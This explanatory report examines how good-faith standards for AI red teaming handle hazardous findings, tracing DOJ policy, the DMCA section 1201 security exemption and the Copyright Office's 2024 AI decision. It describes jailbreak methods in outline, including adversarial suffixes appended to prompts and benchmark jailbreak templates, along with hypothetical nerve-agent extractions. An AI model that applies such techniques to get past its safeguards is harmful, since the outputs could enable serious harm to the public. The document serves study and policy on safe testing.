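# Criteria for good-faith testing of AI systems when the results are dangerous

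## What good-faith testing is, and when a finding is itself dangerous

Good-faith testing means probing a system for flaws so that they can be understood or fixed, while taking care to avoid harm. The idea comes from computer security, where outsiders have long broken into products they do not own and then reported how they did it. Criminals may use the same methods, so prosecutors, lawmakers and companies have written criteria to distinguish them from good-faith testers. Most of these criteria consider why the person broke in, how careful they were, and what happened to the results.

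Rules for good-faith testing were written mostly with software bugs in mind. A researcher finds a hole in a login page and tells the company, the company repairs it, and the details can then usually do little harm. Results from testing an AI model can remain dangerous after the model is fixed. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent still has that explanation after the chatbot is repaired. With an image generator, the result can be a picture that is illegal to possess. A "hazardous finding" is a test result that could help someone do serious harm if it spread, or one that is illegal to create or hold.

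Outside testing of the most capable models, often called frontier models, expanded in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. It said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because some of it could help malicious actors. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would work inside that company. Several safety researchers thought the access was far narrower than OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The developers invited all of these testers, but someone who tests a released model without an invitation depends on the general rules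 about good faith.

### Red teams, jailbreaks and two kinds of model

In security, a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to attack it as an enemy would. AI researchers borrowed the term and broadened it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to testing for many flaws besides security holes, such as hate speech or leaks of personal data, with or without the company's consent.

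A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites instructions for building weapons as an example of such content.

How much a tester risks and how much a report can achieve depend on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its operator's servers, and people use it through an account under terms of service. The operator can change the model's safeguards for everyone at once, and can also close the tester's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run the model on their own machine. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that red teamers favored Meta's Llama models because nobody could lock them out halfway through a study. Open-weight models can still come with conditions. The license for Llama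 2, for example, withdrew the rights of any user who brought its outputs into intellectual property litigation.

Nobody can recall the released copies of an open-weight model. The developer can publish a version that is harder to jailbreak, but a jailbreak that works on the old version will keep working as long as someone has a copy.

### Intent, harm limits and disclosure

In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, and adopted an influential definition of it. The researcher must access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and must use the results "primarily to promote security or safety". Longpre and colleagues apply this definition to AI and extend it to eliciting any behavior that a company's usage policy forbids. The definition's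 three requirements correspond to the kinds of condition found in most tests of good faith: intent, harm limits and disclosure.

Intent is the reason someone runs the test. The word "solely", read literally, excludes a tester who also hopes for a bounty or publicity, while "primarily" does not. Intent is also the hardest condition to check from outside, because a researcher and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence into a chatbot. Longpre and colleagues therefore want protection to depend on what testers did, judged afterwards against published rules, rather than on who they are.

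Harm limits govern how the test proceeds. The researcher commitments that Longpre and colleagues drew up from existing security practice are typical. Researchers must test only the systems that the rules cover, must not disrupt service or destroy data, and, if they come across other people's data, must stop, report it and delete every copy. Rules like these protect the operator and its users. Someone questioning a chatbot from their own account disrupts nothing and sees nobody else's data, so they could comply with nearly all of these rules while collecting instructions for a weapon. The Justice Department's wording refers to harm to the public, which is broad enough to cover that case, but it gives no guidance on what a tester should avoid asking for or how to store the answers.

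The usual practice for disclosing a flaw is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix it before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the customary wait, with continued confidentiality where publication would break the law. A fixed wait makes sense if there is someone to tell and the danger ends once they have acted. AI flaws may not meet either condition. Some jailbreaks work on the models of several companies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk on the proposal, Longpre (2024) described testers hunting for the email addresses of individual employees at each company, without knowing who else used the affected models. Nobody can fix the flaw in copies of an open-weight model that are already on people's machines.

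Disclosure also comes in degrees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a range for invited reviews, from saying nothing, to announcing only that a review took place, to summarizing the findings, to giving a detailed report. Saying nothing lowers the risk of exposing a weakness. An announcement alone gives outsiders no way to judge whether the developer fixed anything.

### The method, the output and the fact

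"Publish the finding" is an ambiguous instruction for an AI study, because a successful test produces more than one thing. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a hosted model will help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, and gets past the safeguards. The tester now has the method that defeated the safeguards, the model's output, and the general fact that this model's safeguards can fail on this subject.

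Suppose the tester asked only about a harmless microbe that the safeguards also block. An attacker would learn nothing from the output, but the method is dangerous because it would presumably work for the real pathogen too. Now suppose the tester asked about the real pathogen, and the operator has since fixed the vulnerability. The method no longer works, but the output, if accurate, is still as dangerous as when the model wrote it.

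How dangerous it is to disclose that a model fails depends on what people already know. If every comparable model is publicly known to fail in the same way, one more announcement adds almost nothing, however dangerous the method and the output may be. But if this is the only model with enough knowledge to help, an attacker learns from the announcement which model to target. This is true even if the tester destroyed the output and used access that the public doesn't have.

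Security rules typically require testers to delete any personal data they obtain in a break-in. This works because testers can usually demonstrate the break-in without the data. In an AI study, the model's output is a large part of the evidence, so a reviewer who cannot read it has to take the tester's word that it was harmful.

A benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard tests for AI, shows one way of handling the three separately. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts across eleven categories of harm, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They treat the mechanism of an attack and the harm it aims at as independent, since the same mechanism can be used for every category of harm and is only one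 of many that could produce a given harm.

Maple and colleagues publish the fact that safeguards fail, as failure rates, but share the exact prompts, reusable templates and code only with authorized auditors and trusted researchers. The rate of unsafe answers rose under attack by about 7.6 percentage points overall and by roughly 21 points for the three smallest models, but fell for three of the larger ones. They report these differences, along with the categories of harm where safeguards weakened most and the broad families of jailbreak that worked best. Developers need this detail to know what to fix, but it also gives attackers a hint about method, so the line between fact and method depends partly on how much detail is published.

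### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several ways information can carry such a risk, and three of them are relevant to testing.

A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without such details. The idea that fission could power a bomb may be all a well-prepared developer needs, and sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that somebody will repeat it. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing out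 the most potent ways to do harm shortens an attacker's search through countless options.

A dangerous output is clearly a data hazard. A method can be a data hazard if the tester prints a working prompt, or an idea hazard if the tester only describes the approach in a sentence. Reporting that a safeguard fails shows that it can be beaten and also draws attention to it. On Bostrom's account, a finding can add risk even when everything the model said was already on the internet, by picking the useful page out of millions. This weakens the defense, often used by testers, that the information was already public.

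Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression tends to backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considers dull, which became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A tester who announces that a result is too dangerous to release runs some of the same risk.

Bostrom limits the term "information hazard" to true information, which makes it hard to apply to AI models, since they often state false things confidently. A recipe that does not work is not an information hazard in his sense, but the tester often cannot tell whether it works, because checking would take a specialist and perhaps an experiment that nobody should run. Bostrom also catalogs the harms that information can cause but expressly leaves aside how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing. Calling a finding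 an information hazard therefore gives a reason for caution, which the value of publishing may still outweigh.

Professional testers of AI models have adopted the term "information hazard". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists as one limitation of red teaming that the process can create information hazards that might enable misuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, gives examples: details of how to acquire chemical or biological weapons or carry out the critical parts of an attack, and little-known details about specific pathogens.

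### Who can act against a tester

Good faith matters in practice because somebody may decide to punish the tester. In the United States, four kinds of parties could do so, and they are bound by different rules.

- A prosecutor can bring criminal charges. The usual basis would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against computer intrusion. Some material, images above all, is also a crime to generate in certain jurisdictions, whether or not the person was red teaming.
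- A copyright owner can sue under section 1201, the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The AI company may itself be that owner. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from section 1201 for AI trustworthiness research, meaning tests of AI systems for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs.
- An AI company can sue over the access itself, since the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims as well as prosecutions, or over a breach of its terms of service. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI sought to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's probing of its model amounted to hacking.
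- An AI company can close the tester's account, for which it needs no court. Longpre and colleagues knew in 2024 of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Lost subscriptions in such cases soon added up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

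A good-faith standard protects testers only from the parties it binds. The Justice Department's 2022 policy restrains federal prosecutors, but a company can still sue a tester who meets the policy's terms or close their account. Some companies promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers, but those promises don't bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues concluded that reliable protection from criminal liability, including for tests that produce illegal content, might require a statute.

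## The security research exemption in US copyright law

In 2022 the Justice Department gave federal prosecutors a definition of good-faith research that comes almost word for word from copyright law. Since 2015 a federal regulation has let security researchers who meet that definition break technical locks on software without violating section 1201. The officials who wrote the regulation had to decide a copyright question, which affected what they asked of researchers who find something dangerous.

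### What section 1201 forbids

Congress enacted section 1201 in 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), to give copyright owners more protection as films, music and books went digital. The section bans breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works and separately bans supplying tools for breaking them.

The ban on circumvention applies to access controls. Under the statute, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, a measure controls access if people ordinarily must apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. Circumventing it means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without that authority. A person can violate the ban without copying anything. Since software is a copyrighted work, the ban covers the encryption on a pacemaker's code as well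 as on a DVD.

The ban on tools covers anyone who makes, imports, offers, provides or otherwise traffics in a technology, product, service or component for circumvention. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it primarily to circumvent, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention. Section 1201(a)(2) bans tools that defeat access controls, and section 1201(b) bans tools that defeat measures protecting a copyright owner's rights, such as the right to control copying.

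Congress thought the circumvention ban might block lawful uses of works, so it created the triennial rulemaking. Every three years, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, takes petitions and evidence from the public. The Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, and recommends exemptions to the Librarian of Congress, who adopts the final rule. Petitioners must show that the ban is likely to hinder noninfringing uses of a particular class of works during the next three years.

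An exemption won this way lifts only the ban on circumvention. Under section 1201(a)(1)(E), it is no defense to a claim under any other provision, including both tool bans. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the next rulemaking, the Office repeated that it has no authority to grant exemptions from the tool bans. A researcher may therefore be allowed to break the lock on a pacemaker and still risk a lawsuit for giving a colleague the program that breaks it. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) noted that the tool ban seemed to apply even where circumvention itself was legal.

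### The permanent exceptions for research

The statute also has permanent exceptions, which do not depend on the rulemaking. Section 1201(g) covers encryption research and section 1201(j) covers security testing. Legislators had worried that the circumvention ban would discourage legitimate work on flaws in encryption, according to a later report to Congress by the U.S. Copyright Office and NTIA. A congressional committee quoted by Digital Law Online expected generally available tools for testing encryption to stay legal.

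To use section 1201(g), a researcher must have obtained a copy of the published work lawfully, must need to circumvent in order to do the research, and must have made a good-faith effort to get authorization first. The act must not infringe copyright or violate any other law. Whoever decides the case must then weigh at least three factors:

- whether the researcher spread the findings and, if so, whether in a way reasonably calculated to advance knowledge of encryption or in a way that facilitates infringement or other lawbreaking, "including a violation of privacy or breach of security";
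- whether the researcher is studying, working in, or trained or experienced in the field;
- whether the researcher gave the copyright owner notice of the findings, and when.

Section 1201(j) is stricter about permission. It defines security testing as accessing a computer, system or network solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, "with the authorization of the owner or operator", so an attempt to get permission is not enough. One factor in whether a tester qualifies for the exemption is whether they used the resulting information solely to promote the owner's or operator's security, or shared it directly with the system's developer. Another is whether they used or kept it in a way that does not facilitate infringement or other lawbreaking, again including breaches of privacy and security.

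Under both exceptions, a court therefore considers what happened to the findings, including whether anyone who could act on them was told. But notice to the owner or developer is only one factor, with no deadline or fixed weight, so a researcher who publishes before giving notice cannot know in advance how a court would judge that decision.

The two exceptions also partly relax the ban on circumvention tools. An encryption researcher may build such a tool and give it to a collaborator or to someone verifying the work. A security tester may develop and distribute tools for the sole purpose of permitted testing, as long as the tools do not "otherwise" violate section 1201(a)(2). Neither exception applies to section 1201(b), which bans tools that defeat copy protection.

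### The Felten episode

An early dispute showed the limits of these exceptions. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group working on copy protection for music, invited the public to try to defeat several of its technologies. Most were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording for players to detect. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, tried with colleagues from the university, Rice University and Xerox's research center. They gave up the chance of a cash prize, which would have required them to keep their methods confidential, and reported that they had defeated the watermarks.

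The team planned to present a paper at an academic workshop in April 2001. Shortly before the workshop, a Recording Industry Association of America executive who was also an officer of the music initiative wrote to Felten that disclosing the team's findings could expose the researchers to action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper and in June asked a federal court to declare that they could publish it. The industry groups said they had never meant to sue, and the team presented the paper at another conference that August. The judge dismissed the case in November, and no court ever decided whether publication would have been legal.

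The exceptions gave Felten little protection. Section 1201(g) defines encryption technology as scrambling and descrambling information with mathematical formulas, whereas a watermark hides a signal in music that anyone can still play. Section 1201(j) covers access to computers, but the team had studied audio files. If the watermarks counted as copy protection, a claim that the paper was a banned tool could fall under section 1201(b), to which neither exception applies.

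The industry had invited the attack, so the test itself was hardly in dispute. The threat was over publishing the method. Permission to test had not settled what the researchers could do with the result.

### How the 2015 exemption came about

The first temporary exemptions for security research were narrow. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress exempted research on copy-protected music CDs, and in 2010 he exempted research on the locks protecting video games on personal computers. For the 2015 round, academic researchers asked for an exemption covering software on every kind of system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked for one covering vehicles, and a coalition of patients and researchers asked for one covering implanted medical devices.

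The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), the Register's recommendation, records their complaints about the permanent exceptions. Many security flaws have nothing to do with encryption, so section 1201(g) doesn't reach them. Section 1201(j) requires authorization from the "owner or operator", who can refuse and can be hard to identify when the same software runs on many devices. A researcher who wants to publish to benefit the public is also not working solely for the owner's security. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), another digital rights group, added that section 1201(j) doesn't provide for someone who stumbles on a flaw while researching something else.

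Most of the evidence that section 1201 was deterring research was testimony. Charlie Miller, who studies vehicle security, said he knew of others who stayed out of the field because they feared legal trouble. Jerome Radcliffe, who studies medical devices, had limited his work to the unlocked parts of devices. General Motors replied that these were anecdotes, and that in one of the petitioners' own examples, a legal threat from Texas Instruments had not stopped the study. But research that nobody starts is hard to document, so anecdotes may have been the best evidence available.

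The Register concluded that access controls had hindered legitimate research. She judged that good-faith security research on the devices at issue was likely to be fair use, and so noninfringing. She also found the permanent exceptions inadequate, writing that section 1201(j) did "not seem sufficiently robust in light of the perils of today's connected world."

The exemption the Librarian adopted (Federal Register, 2015) was much narrower than the academics had wanted. It covered consumer devices (including voting machines), motorized land vehicles, and implantable medical devices with their monitoring systems. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully and work in a "controlled environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The circumvention could not violate "any applicable law". The Register of Copyrights had rejected a general exemption because the evidence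 was mostly about consumer products, while the request would also have covered nuclear power plants and air traffic control.

### What the safety agencies feared

Carmakers, device makers and software companies warned that the findings themselves could be dangerous. General Motors argued that spreading details of how a car's electronic controls work would make vehicles less safe, because even well-meaning owners might use them to modify their cars. The Intellectual Property Owners Association argued that if a researcher published a flaw in a medical device, patients could be exposed to attack for the one or two years that regulators might need to approve a fix.

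The petitioners answered that scholars and government agencies had widely rejected secrecy as a way to protect insecure systems. The medical device coalition argued that programming errors threatened patients more than attackers did.

The Copyright Office wrote to the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration in May 2015. All three replied with significant reservations in letters dated between July and September. The Department of Transportation feared that outside researchers might not understand how circumvention could affect a car's safety, or how hard it can be to get a fix to cars already on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency worried mainly about a related request to let owners modify their vehicles, because people often do so to gain engine power, which increases emissions.

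Testing on systems in use was a particular worry. News reports had described a researcher probing the systems of a commercial airliner in flight. At the hearings the petitioners agreed that nobody should test live systems, and the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote afterwards that good-faith researchers never test medical devices implanted in patients. That July, after the hearings, news reports described researchers remotely taking control of a Jeep's steering, brakes and transmission. One was by a journalist who had been in the car on a highway.

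The Register addressed several of the agencies' concerns in the exemption. She delayed it by twelve months, except for voting machines, so that other parts of government could prepare. She required a controlled setting because agencies had insisted that research not put the public at risk. At the Food and Drug Administration's suggestion, she excluded any medical device that a patient was using or would later use. These measures address physical risks from the testing or give regulators time to respond, but none restricts what a researcher may reveal afterwards.

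### Notice to vendors

The companies asked for the exemption to require researchers to report a flaw to the software developer or manufacturer before disclosing it to the public, so that there would be time to fix it before attackers heard of it.

Researchers disagreed. Some opposed any such rule, arguing that good-faith researchers already followed published guidelines, that companies would ignore flaws nobody could reveal, and that a compulsory delay would restrict speech protected by the First Amendment. Others were willing to accept a flexible standard. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, testified that warning the public at once may sometimes be wiser than waiting for a manufacturer. Several researchers proposed using the disclosure standards of the International Organization for Standardization. When opponents objected that these were proprietary and not publicly available, a group of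 academics drafted practices meant to mirror them.

The Register supported responsible disclosure but declined to write a rule for it, because opinion was sharply divided and the matter was difficult to settle in a copyright rulemaking. Instead, she drew on what she saw as the basic intent of section 1201(j) and required researchers to use the information from their research "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the devices or their users.

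A researcher can therefore notify the manufacturer first or publish immediately, and can argue in either case that safety was the main aim. This flexibility helps when a finding is hazardous, because the exemption contains no duty to publish and the researcher can report that a flaw exists while withholding the details.

### The limits dropped in 2018 and 2021

| Version | Place in 37 CFR 201.40 | Systems covered | Setting | Other laws |
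|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | (b)(7) | Lawfully acquired consumer devices, land vehicles and implantable medical devices | Controlled environment designed to avoid harm | Circumvention must not violate any applicable law |
| 2018 | (b)(11) | Any lawfully acquired device, or any computer system with its owner's or operator's authorization | Environment designed to avoid harm | Same as 2015 |
| 2021 | (b)(16) | Same as 2018 | Same as 2018 | Not a condition, but researchers remain liable under other laws |
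| 2024 | (b)(18) | Same as 2018 | Same as 2018 | Same as 2021 |

The twelve-month delay ended in October 2016. In the next rulemaking, the Office planned to renew the 2015 exemption unchanged. Felten and a fellow computer scientist, J. Alex Halderman, welcomed this plan in a joint comment that also described the device categories the exemption covered. The dispute was over whether to broaden the exemption. CDT (2018) opposed the list of devices, arguing that harmful flaws can turn up in any product and that if researchers had to wait for the next rulemaking whenever they found one in a new type of device, the damage would already be done.

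The version that took effect on October 28, 2018 (Federal Register, 2018) has no device list. The Librarian also allowed researchers to work on a computer, system or network that they did not own if its owner or operator authorized it, as the text reproduced in TLPC's *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption* shows. This allowed research on large installations that no researcher could buy. The Librarian removed the word "controlled" as well, which could have been read as confining researchers to a laboratory.

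Until 2021, the exemption still required compliance with "any applicable law." A researcher who violated another law while circumventing therefore lost the exemption and faced a copyright claim on top of any penalty under that law. The scope of some of those laws was uncertain. CDT had complained in 2015 that similar wording in section 1201(j) "imports ambiguities" from other statutes, above all the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

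The 2021 version replaced the condition with a warning that research covered by the exemption may still bring liability under other laws. NTIA had suggested much the same solution in 2015, proposing to address the safety agencies' concerns with a statement that the exemption does not excuse anyone from other laws. GitHub, which hosts software projects, credited the Office in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) with acknowledging and trying to remove the ambiguity that developers had complained about.

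Nobody opposed renewing the security research exemption in 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), petitioners cited research on voting machines, smartphones and equipment used in finance. The Librarian of Congress renewed the exemption, which moved to 37 CFR 201.40(b)(18). The same rule rejected a separate exemption for AI trustworthiness research.

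### The current definition, clause by clause

The exemption protects people making noninfringing uses of computer programs. To meet its definition of good-faith security research, the researcher must access the program "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability. "Solely" applies to the reason for access, while the test for later use of the results is "primarily". The regulation doesn't explain what "good-faith" adds to "testing", or what counts as a security flaw.

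The researcher must also work "in an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". This requires precautions, so a researcher who tests a car's brakes on a closed track with sensible safeguards should meet it even if something goes wrong. Testing them on a highway without safeguards should fail the requirement even if nobody gets hurt. "Any harm" is broad, but the dispute behind the clause was about cars in motion and devices inside patients.

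The researcher must then use the information primarily to make the whole class of devices that run the program, or the people who use them, safer or more secure. This requirement is more permissive than section 1201(j), which emphasizes the security of a single owner or operator. A paper that warns every owner of a car model easily meets it.

The last part of the definition forbids using or maintaining the information "in a manner that facilitates copyright infringement". The obvious case is a researcher who decrypts a program and leaves the decrypted copy where others can take it.

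Separately from its definition of good-faith security research, the exemption requires that the program run on a device the researcher acquired lawfully, or on a system whose owner or operator has authorized the work. A researcher can therefore test an open-weight model on their own computer, but would need the operator's authorization to test a hosted one.

By its terms, the exemption is no defense to claims under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An operator who cannot sue a researcher for circumvention may still be able to sue for unauthorized access.

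### Infringement and physical danger

The exemption's only express ban on how researchers use or keep their findings concerns copyright infringement. Congress went further in the permanent exceptions in sections 1201(g) and 1201(j), under which it counts against researchers if they handled their findings in a way that facilitated a breach of security. The Register followed the language of section 1201(j) where she thought it appropriate, but the exemption's sentence on using and maintaining information kept the reference to infringement and left out the one to security. The old condition about "any applicable law" did not make up for this omission, because it applied to circumvention and not to what researchers did with the results.

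Suppose a researcher buys an insulin pump, breaks the lock on its software, and discovers how to trigger a fatal dose by radio. She then leaves two files on an unprotected server: a decrypted copy of the manufacturer's software and a program that carries out the attack. Leaving the decrypted copy there violates an express term of the exemption because it makes copyright infringement easier, but no express term deals with the attack program, even though it could kill someone.

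The manufacturer could still argue that she had lost the exemption, because leaving a dangerous file in the open hardly promotes the safety of people who use pumps. But the exemption depends on what she primarily did with the information, and she would have a reasonable answer if she had also reported the flaw and published a careful warning. The manufacturer might argue instead that her server was part of an "environment" that she had failed to design to avoid harm. The wording allows this, but the clause applies to where she carried out the testing, and its history is about physical safety during a test. Either argument might succeed in an extreme case, but a careful researcher could not learn from either one how to store a dangerous file, who may see it, or when to destroy it.

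The exemption fits less well when the danger has little to do with the machine. The people at risk from the pump are its users, whose safety the exemption expressly mentions. But if a tester gets instructions for a poison from a chatbot, the eventual victim may never have used the chatbot.

The copyright setting explains much of this. The Librarian may lift the circumvention ban only for noninfringing uses, and four of the five factors she must examine under the statute concern the availability, use or market value of copyrighted works. In 2015 the Register agreed with NTIA that the safety concerns had "at best a very tenuous nexus to copyright protection", though she considered them serious. The fifth factor allows the Librarian to consider anything else she thinks appropriate, and safety concerns entered the 2015 exemption that way. She could presumably use it again to attach a condition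 about dangerous findings. A petition to renew the current exemption cannot add such a condition, because the Office's 2026 rules limit renewal petitions to the existing text.

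## The Copyright Office's 2024 decision on AI trustworthiness research

In the same October 2024 rule, the Librarian of Congress renewed the security research exemption and refused a similar one for AI. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, had recommended the refusal, although she thought the research was valuable and probably lawful under copyright law. She reasoned that jailbreaking a chatbot is probably not circumvention under section 1201, so people who do it did not need an exemption. She therefore did not have to address what a good-faith tester should do with dangerous output.

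### From bias to "harmful outputs"

Jonathan Weiss, of a company called Chinnu, started the process in 2023. His *Petition for New Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* asked for permission to circumvent the access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He also wanted researchers to be free to share their findings and techniques. In return, they would have to show that they mainly meant to identify and address bias, protect personal data, and work with developers on whatever they found.

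Larger groups soon took up the idea. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for reporting security flaws, argued that an exemption for bias alone would be too narrow. So did OpenPolicy, a policy firm, and the Hacking Policy Council, which promotes legal protection for security research. They wanted to include infringement, sexual imagery and other harms that are not security flaws, and Weiss agreed. In the recommendation that the U.S. Copyright Office published in October 2024, Perlmutter quotes the council's examples of research that the security exemption might not protect, including manipulating a generative system "to produce synthetic child abuse material". The supporters were therefore seeking protection for some tests whose results could be illegal to possess.

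A group of academics, including Longpre and Kevin Klyman, joined them in March 2024. The council had first called the work "alignment" research, but the academics preferred "trustworthiness" as a broader and more common word. By then the proposal covered tests for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs".

Perlmutter accepted this breadth. One study the council cited had tried jailbreaks on thirteen kinds of request that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, from malware and physical harm to political lobbying and legal advice. She observed that the researchers' techniques and reporting hardly varied with the subject, and treated it all as one kind of research. This is reasonable in copyright law, where the main question is how someone got past a digital lock. But a hazardous finding such as working malware needs more care than most others, including bad legal advice.

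The opponents mostly represented copyright owners and software companies. ACT | The App Association, a trade group, warned of damage to "all software markets". The organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared more piracy, and pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions. The film, music, video game and news industries, which filed together as Joint Creators, said the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break. They also argued that terms of service were the real obstacle, and that it was too early to make new law for AI through a copyright rulemaking.

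### The proposed definition

The final wording is in the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum of an August meeting with the Copyright Office. It adapts the security exemption to AI trustworthiness research. Researchers would have to access a program solely for good-faith testing or investigation of the four listed problems, and use what they learned primarily to promote the "trustworthiness of the AI system". It keeps the other clauses, on a safe environment, copyright infringement, lawful acquisition or authorization, and liability under other laws.

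The two groups told the Office that these safeguards were "identical to provisions present in current exemptions" and added none for dangerous content. Their text allowed researchers to look for "harmful outputs" but didn't specify how to store them, who may read them, or whether to publish them. It also no longer included Weiss's condition about working with developers.

Suppose a tester uses her own laptop and account to get a hosted model to explain how to make a nerve agent. She then posts the complete answer online with a paper on how the safeguards failed. She ran the test solely to investigate harmful outputs, and nobody was harmed during it. She can argue that her paper was meant to make the system more trustworthy, and the recipe doesn't infringe anyone's copyright. She most clearly fails the condition about the operator's authorization, which is unrelated to the danger of nerve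 agents.

The new text was looser than the original in one way. The security exemption refers to the safety of a device's users, but the AI version mentioned only the trustworthiness of the system. A court might still have read safety into "trustworthiness", because the drafters meant the word to include preventing harm.

### Letters from the Justice Department and Senator Warner

The letters officials sent about the AI proposal in spring 2024 were more supportive than those the safety agencies sent in 2015.

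The first came in April from the Justice Department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section. The section argued that good-faith research into harmful AI output could protect the public much as computer security research had, and deserved a similar exemption. It wrote that the existing exemption already covered many studies of the security of AI models, but perhaps not studies of bias and other "harmful and unlawful outputs". It also considered measures to reduce risk a necessary part of good faith.

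Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Office in May, urging it to consider extending the security exemption to safety flaws, including bias and other harmful outputs. He also asked for clear signs of good faith where research undermines provenance tools, which help people tell where media came from.

The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers replied that they agreed with Warner about signs of good faith and had included safeguards in their text for that reason. But they had copied those safeguards from the security exemption, and the clauses did not specify which precautions a tester should take after obtaining a dangerous answer or how to demonstrate good faith.

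### Narrowing the request

Perlmutter first narrowed the proposal to what the evidence supported. She limited it to generative AI because the supporters had cited no examples of section 1201 impeding research on other kinds of AI. Longpre, a panelist in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4* (2024), had called the distinction between generative and other AI "a little bit artificial". Perlmutter left out phones, televisions and other devices because nobody had given examples of research on them. She also left out open-weight models, whose testers had no accounts to lose.

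That left hosted generative systems, such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The wording borrowed from the security exemption would have been useless for these, because it covered only researchers with the operator's authorization, who would not need an exemption. The supporters were complaining about operators who refused authorization, so Perlmutter considered whether to exempt circumvention on a hosted system without the operator's permission.

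### Fair use, and what researchers did with harmful output

She then considered whether the research would infringe copyright. A hosted system usually includes several programs besides the model, such as ones that provide the interface, filter inputs and outputs, or enforce limits on use. Copyright probably protects at least some of these programs. The law was unsettled on whether it protects the model itself, and chatbot users may interact only with a program that passes their messages to the model.

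Perlmutter left these points open because she thought the research would probably be fair use in any case. All four fair use factors favored the researchers. The researchers used the programs to produce new information about flaws, the programs were mostly functional, little copying was necessary, and a study of a chatbot does not compete with it.

In this part of her analysis she also described how researchers reduced the risk of harm when they shared their results. They added disclaimers, withheld the model's outputs, printed only a few examples, or redacted or shortened the harmful parts. The study of thirteen kinds of request opened with a disclaimer and shortened the model's output. Daniel Kang and colleagues, who had adapted standard computer security attacks to language models, printed seven examples. Andy Zou and colleagues shortened the few examples in the body of their paper but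 printed four complete outputs in an appendix, after a warning.

Some of these precautions protect the public much better than others. Redaction can keep a recipe from an attacker, while a disclaimer only warns readers about unpleasant content. The precautions also deal mostly with a model's output, but a study's method may be more dangerous. Zou and colleagues had shown that adding seemingly random text to the end of a prompt could make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and shortening the model's answers does not stop such a technique from spreading.

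Perlmutter described the research to decide whether it infringed copyright, and did not compare these practices or say which of them, if any, good faith requires. A study that printed every output in full could pass the same four-factor test, because the test measures the effect on the copyright owner's work.

### Why she blamed the operators

The supporters still had to prove that section 1201 was hindering the research. Perlmutter thought the cause was the operators' control over their systems. An operator can close an account, limit how much anyone may use a model, change the model mid-study, or not disclose which model is running. An exemption would not stop any of this. She quoted the academics' comment that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". She also cited the 2024 safe harbor paper, in which several of them had acknowledged that legal protection does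 not prevent suspensions.

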